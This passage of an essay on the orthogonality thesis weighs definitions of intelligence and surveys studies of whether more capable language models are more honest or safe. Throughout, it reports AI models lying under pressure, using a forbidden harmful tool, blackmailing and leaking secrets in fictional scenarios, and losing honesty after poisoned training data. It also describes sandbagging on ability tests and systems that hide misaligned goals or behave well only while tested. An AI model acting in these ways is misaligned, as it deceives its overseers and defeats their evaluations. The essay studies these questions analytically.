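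None of this is relevant to the independence claim. We can't learn from the formula which rewards developers will choose, or whether a trained system will pursue what they meant to reward.

### A learner without lasting goals

Chollet's set-up scores responses and assigns values to tasks, but it gives the learner no final goals. He assumes that the learner aims to write good programs, without modelling why. Because the learner also starts every task afresh, it could not carry a goal from one task to the next.

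Chollet's definition therefore permits the possibility claim, since a task can reward anything that a scoring rule can express. But a system could score extremely high and have no lasting goals. For example, a machine could receive a few examples of a puzzle, write a program that solves it, and then do nothing until the next puzzle arrives. It could learn far more efficiently than any person without ever trying to change anything in the world.

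A risk argument that uses this definition needs a separate premise of *goal-directedness*, namely that some very efficient learners will have final goals that persist across tasks and will act on them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes a similar assumption explicit. It explains that the claim that agents tend to seek power is about agents that have final goals and choose good means to them.

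The premise is plausible. A skill program that ran a company for a year would behave as if it had a goal for that year, and businesses have reasons to want such programs. But a goal that comes from the task's scoring rule ends with the task. For the goal to last, developers would have to build learners with standing goals, or training would have to produce such goals by accident. Chollet's measure gives no evidence about whether a learner has standing goals, because a learner's efficiency at a task doesn't depend on what it does between tasks.

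### Could reflection on goals be a skill?

Müller and Cannon expect a generally intelligent machine to reflect on its goals. The scope in Chollet's formula can include any task with a scoring rule, so we could try to include reflection on goals as a task. Each situation would describe an agent, its goal and its circumstances, and the learner would have to say whether the agent should keep, change or give up the goal. The scoring rule would be difficult to write because we would have to decide which answers are right.

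If we use an agent's existing goal to judge whether it should change that goal, the right answer is nearly always to keep it, as Häggström argued about the paperclip maker. An efficient learner would soon learn to recommend this. If a panel of people grades the answers, the learner will learn what the panel approves of. Moral truths, if there are any, would be a better standard, but there is no agreed list of them.

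*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defines wisdom as the capacity to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, and rejects the view that wisdom is only intelligence with more computing power and better data. It concedes that wisdom is currently harder to measure, because there are benchmarks for intelligence but, at best, evidence from individual cases for wisdom. This is probably partly because there is no agreed set of correct answers to score against.

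Even with an answer key, a system could learn to reflect well without adopting better goals. Chollet measures the responses of the program that a system writes, so the system could write a program that gives excellent advice about goals without following that advice itself, just as a student can get top marks in ethics and still cheat.

A tester could score actions instead of advice, for example by setting a task where the program must give something up to do the right thing. To pass, the program would have to behave well, at least during the test. But a program that had adopted better goals would get the same score as one that behaved well only to earn a high score.

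The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker could not realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and that its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer keeps the possibility claim consistent, but it means we could not be sure of any machine's final goal without knowing how it would respond to every argument it might encounter.

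### Capabilities and propensities

Researchers can use psychometrics to test the independence claim by measuring what a system can do (its *capabilities*) separately from what it tends to do (its *propensities*).

The mathematics differs because a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. In an example from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second option is best. An overcautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The chance of choosing correctly is

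$$P = A \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b_l)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(b_u - \theta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the system's aversion to risk, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the suitable range, $a$ sets how steeply the curve falls at the limits, and $A$ makes its peak 100 per cent. In the example, the limits are −3 and 1. If $a$ is about 1.65, the chance of success is 100 per cent at −1, halfway between the limits, about 54 per cent at either limit, and only about 4 per cent at 3. If there is no upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula turns into the ordinary two-parameter model of ability.

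The researchers instructed 12 language models to show four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond their knowledge, at seven levels. For most combinations of model and tendency, the requested and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or more. This modestly supports the possibility claim, since the same model could be cautious or reckless depending on its instructions. But willingness to take risks is not a final goal, and a model that follows such instructions may only be role-playing.

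In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 28 propensities. Some of these, such as altruism, Machiavellianism and the need for power, are closer to the concerns of the risk argument. To check their questions, they had a language model judge what range of levels each question was meant to suit. Its ratings matched the intended range exactly for only 31 per cent of questions, though for 83 per cent both ends of the range were within one level of those intended. This check does not show what propensities any system has.

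### Do more capable models behave better?

*Safetywashing* (2024) sets out a simple way to study the relation. Researchers reduce each model's results on many ability tests to one number, then correlate it with the model's score on a safety test. A high correlation is hard to interpret, because the safety test may be measuring ability. For instance, a model can give more true answers simply because it knows more.

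*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by putting models under pressure to lie and separately testing what they believe. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be less honest (a correlation of −0.60). But *DeepSight* (2026) found that small open models and the light "Flash" versions of commercial models did worse than larger models on three honesty tests, including MASK.

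Other studies have equally mixed results. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that larger and newer models were generally less deceptive in response to ordinary prompts, but GPT-4.1 scored higher for deceptive intention than its predecessor, GPT-4o. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models for use by the Dutch government, found a weak positive relationship between factual accuracy and honesty, yet GPT-5 ranked first for accuracy and last for honesty.

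The relation between reasoning and truthfulness can even reverse. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.989 across eight models from one family, and above +0.78 across larger models from several families. The paper attributes the change to scale, but differences between developers could explain some of it, since only the larger models come from several families.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tries to remove skill from the measurement. An agent has a task and two tools, one safe and the other harmful and explicitly forbidden. The safe tool always returns an error, and increasingly urgent messages press the agent to finish. The harmful tool needs no input, so using it takes no special ability. The correlation between general capability and the tendency to behave safely was only about 0.10.

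Small samples probably explain some of the disagreement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, at first saw a strong trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

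They also tested whether models with more academic knowledge were more likely to avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 for 21 models, which suggests that more knowledgeable models behave worse, but it shrank to −0.16 when they pooled 40 models. Among models from the same developer, it averaged close to zero.

Experiments that change one model avoid the problem of comparing developers. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing 1 per cent of misaligned examples into the training data of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reduced its honesty by 25 per cent. Neither of the two models tested showed a systematic decline in ability. A developer could therefore make a model much less honest without ordinary ability tests detecting the change.

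These results don't support the claim that more capable models generally have better or worse values. They also don't establish that capability and values are independent, because the correlation depends on which models are in the sample and how their developers trained them. If every company trained its strongest models most carefully for honesty, capability would correlate positively with honesty, but the correlation would reflect company policy and might vanish when the policy changed.

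*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* stresses that language models show considerable moral understanding, which makes them less prone to exploit badly worded instructions. But it accepts that goals may generalize wrongly in new environments, and that a system with misaligned goals may have a reason to hide them. Moral understanding is a capability, and the studies of lying suggest that it does not reliably produce honest behaviour.

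### The assumption of full effort

An ability test measures what a system can do only if the system tries. Suppose a machine of ability 2 faces questions of difficulty 0 under the one-parameter model. It should get 88 per cent right. If it deliberately spoils 43 per cent of the answers it would have got right, its score falls to 50 per cent, and the tester will estimate its ability as 0.

This *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose, can also distort a study of the independence claim. If ten models are equally able, but the five honest ones score 80 per cent while the five dishonest ones hold back and score 60 per cent, ability and honesty will seem perfectly correlated although they are unrelated.

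A system can also underperform without any plan to deceive. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* notes that models told to be very cautious about what they know may withhold correct answers, which a tester who ignored the caution would mistake for ignorance. When the researchers predicted which questions models would get right, adding propensities to the ability ratings improved accuracy only from about 0.67 to 0.69, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. They expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social situations.

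A model's opinions can have a similar effect. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how much less faithfully models handle a text when they disagree with it. The gap was 7 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. A reading test made up of texts the models disagree with could make the larger model look like the worse reader.

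The other definitions also need the assumption that the system is making a full effort. On Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that holds back gets a low score, and the formula has no term for what it could have done. Chollet's set-up assumes full effort from the start, so if a system isn't trying to write good programs, a low score may mean that it learns badly or that it has other aims.

### Why would a wider view stop at the goal?

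Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that can consider a problem more broadly would not also question its own goal. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, a machine can question its goal, but doing so does not in itself raise its score, and whoever chose the reward decides whether it is worth earning.

Under Chollet's definition, we need a premise about goal-directedness before we can say whether an intelligent system would question and revise its goals. A system without lasting goals has none to question. If it does have lasting goals, its score for skill-acquisition efficiency still doesn't show whether it would revise them.

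Psychometrics makes part of the question testable. Testers could measure how well a system reasons about goals, and separately how often it changes its behaviour as a result. They might find systems that do both, or systems that reason very well about goals without changing their behaviour. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending their ability scales to propensities that affect safety, which would be a start, but the scales could not show whether a change of goal was an improvement.

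Whether a machine would act on moral truths it recognises depends on whether some reasons bind it whatever its goal, and philosophers disagree about whether such reasons exist. Häggström imagines a Go-playing machine that works out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering. It could accept either statement as true and still disregard it, because its goal is to win at Go. Müller and Cannon contrast Kant, who thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and better motivation, with Hume, who denied it. Bostrom has said that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume's view but does not depend on it.

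Häggström, developing a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If there is a single moral truth that every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers and obeys, the goal would always settle in the same place. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of places where it could settle, and developers would have to choose a starting goal that leads to a good one.

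A machine that reached the moral truth by reflection might still not be safe for people. Häggström cites Bostrom's example in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximized. A superintelligence that acted on this truth would have a strong reason to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they do not endorse those arguments.
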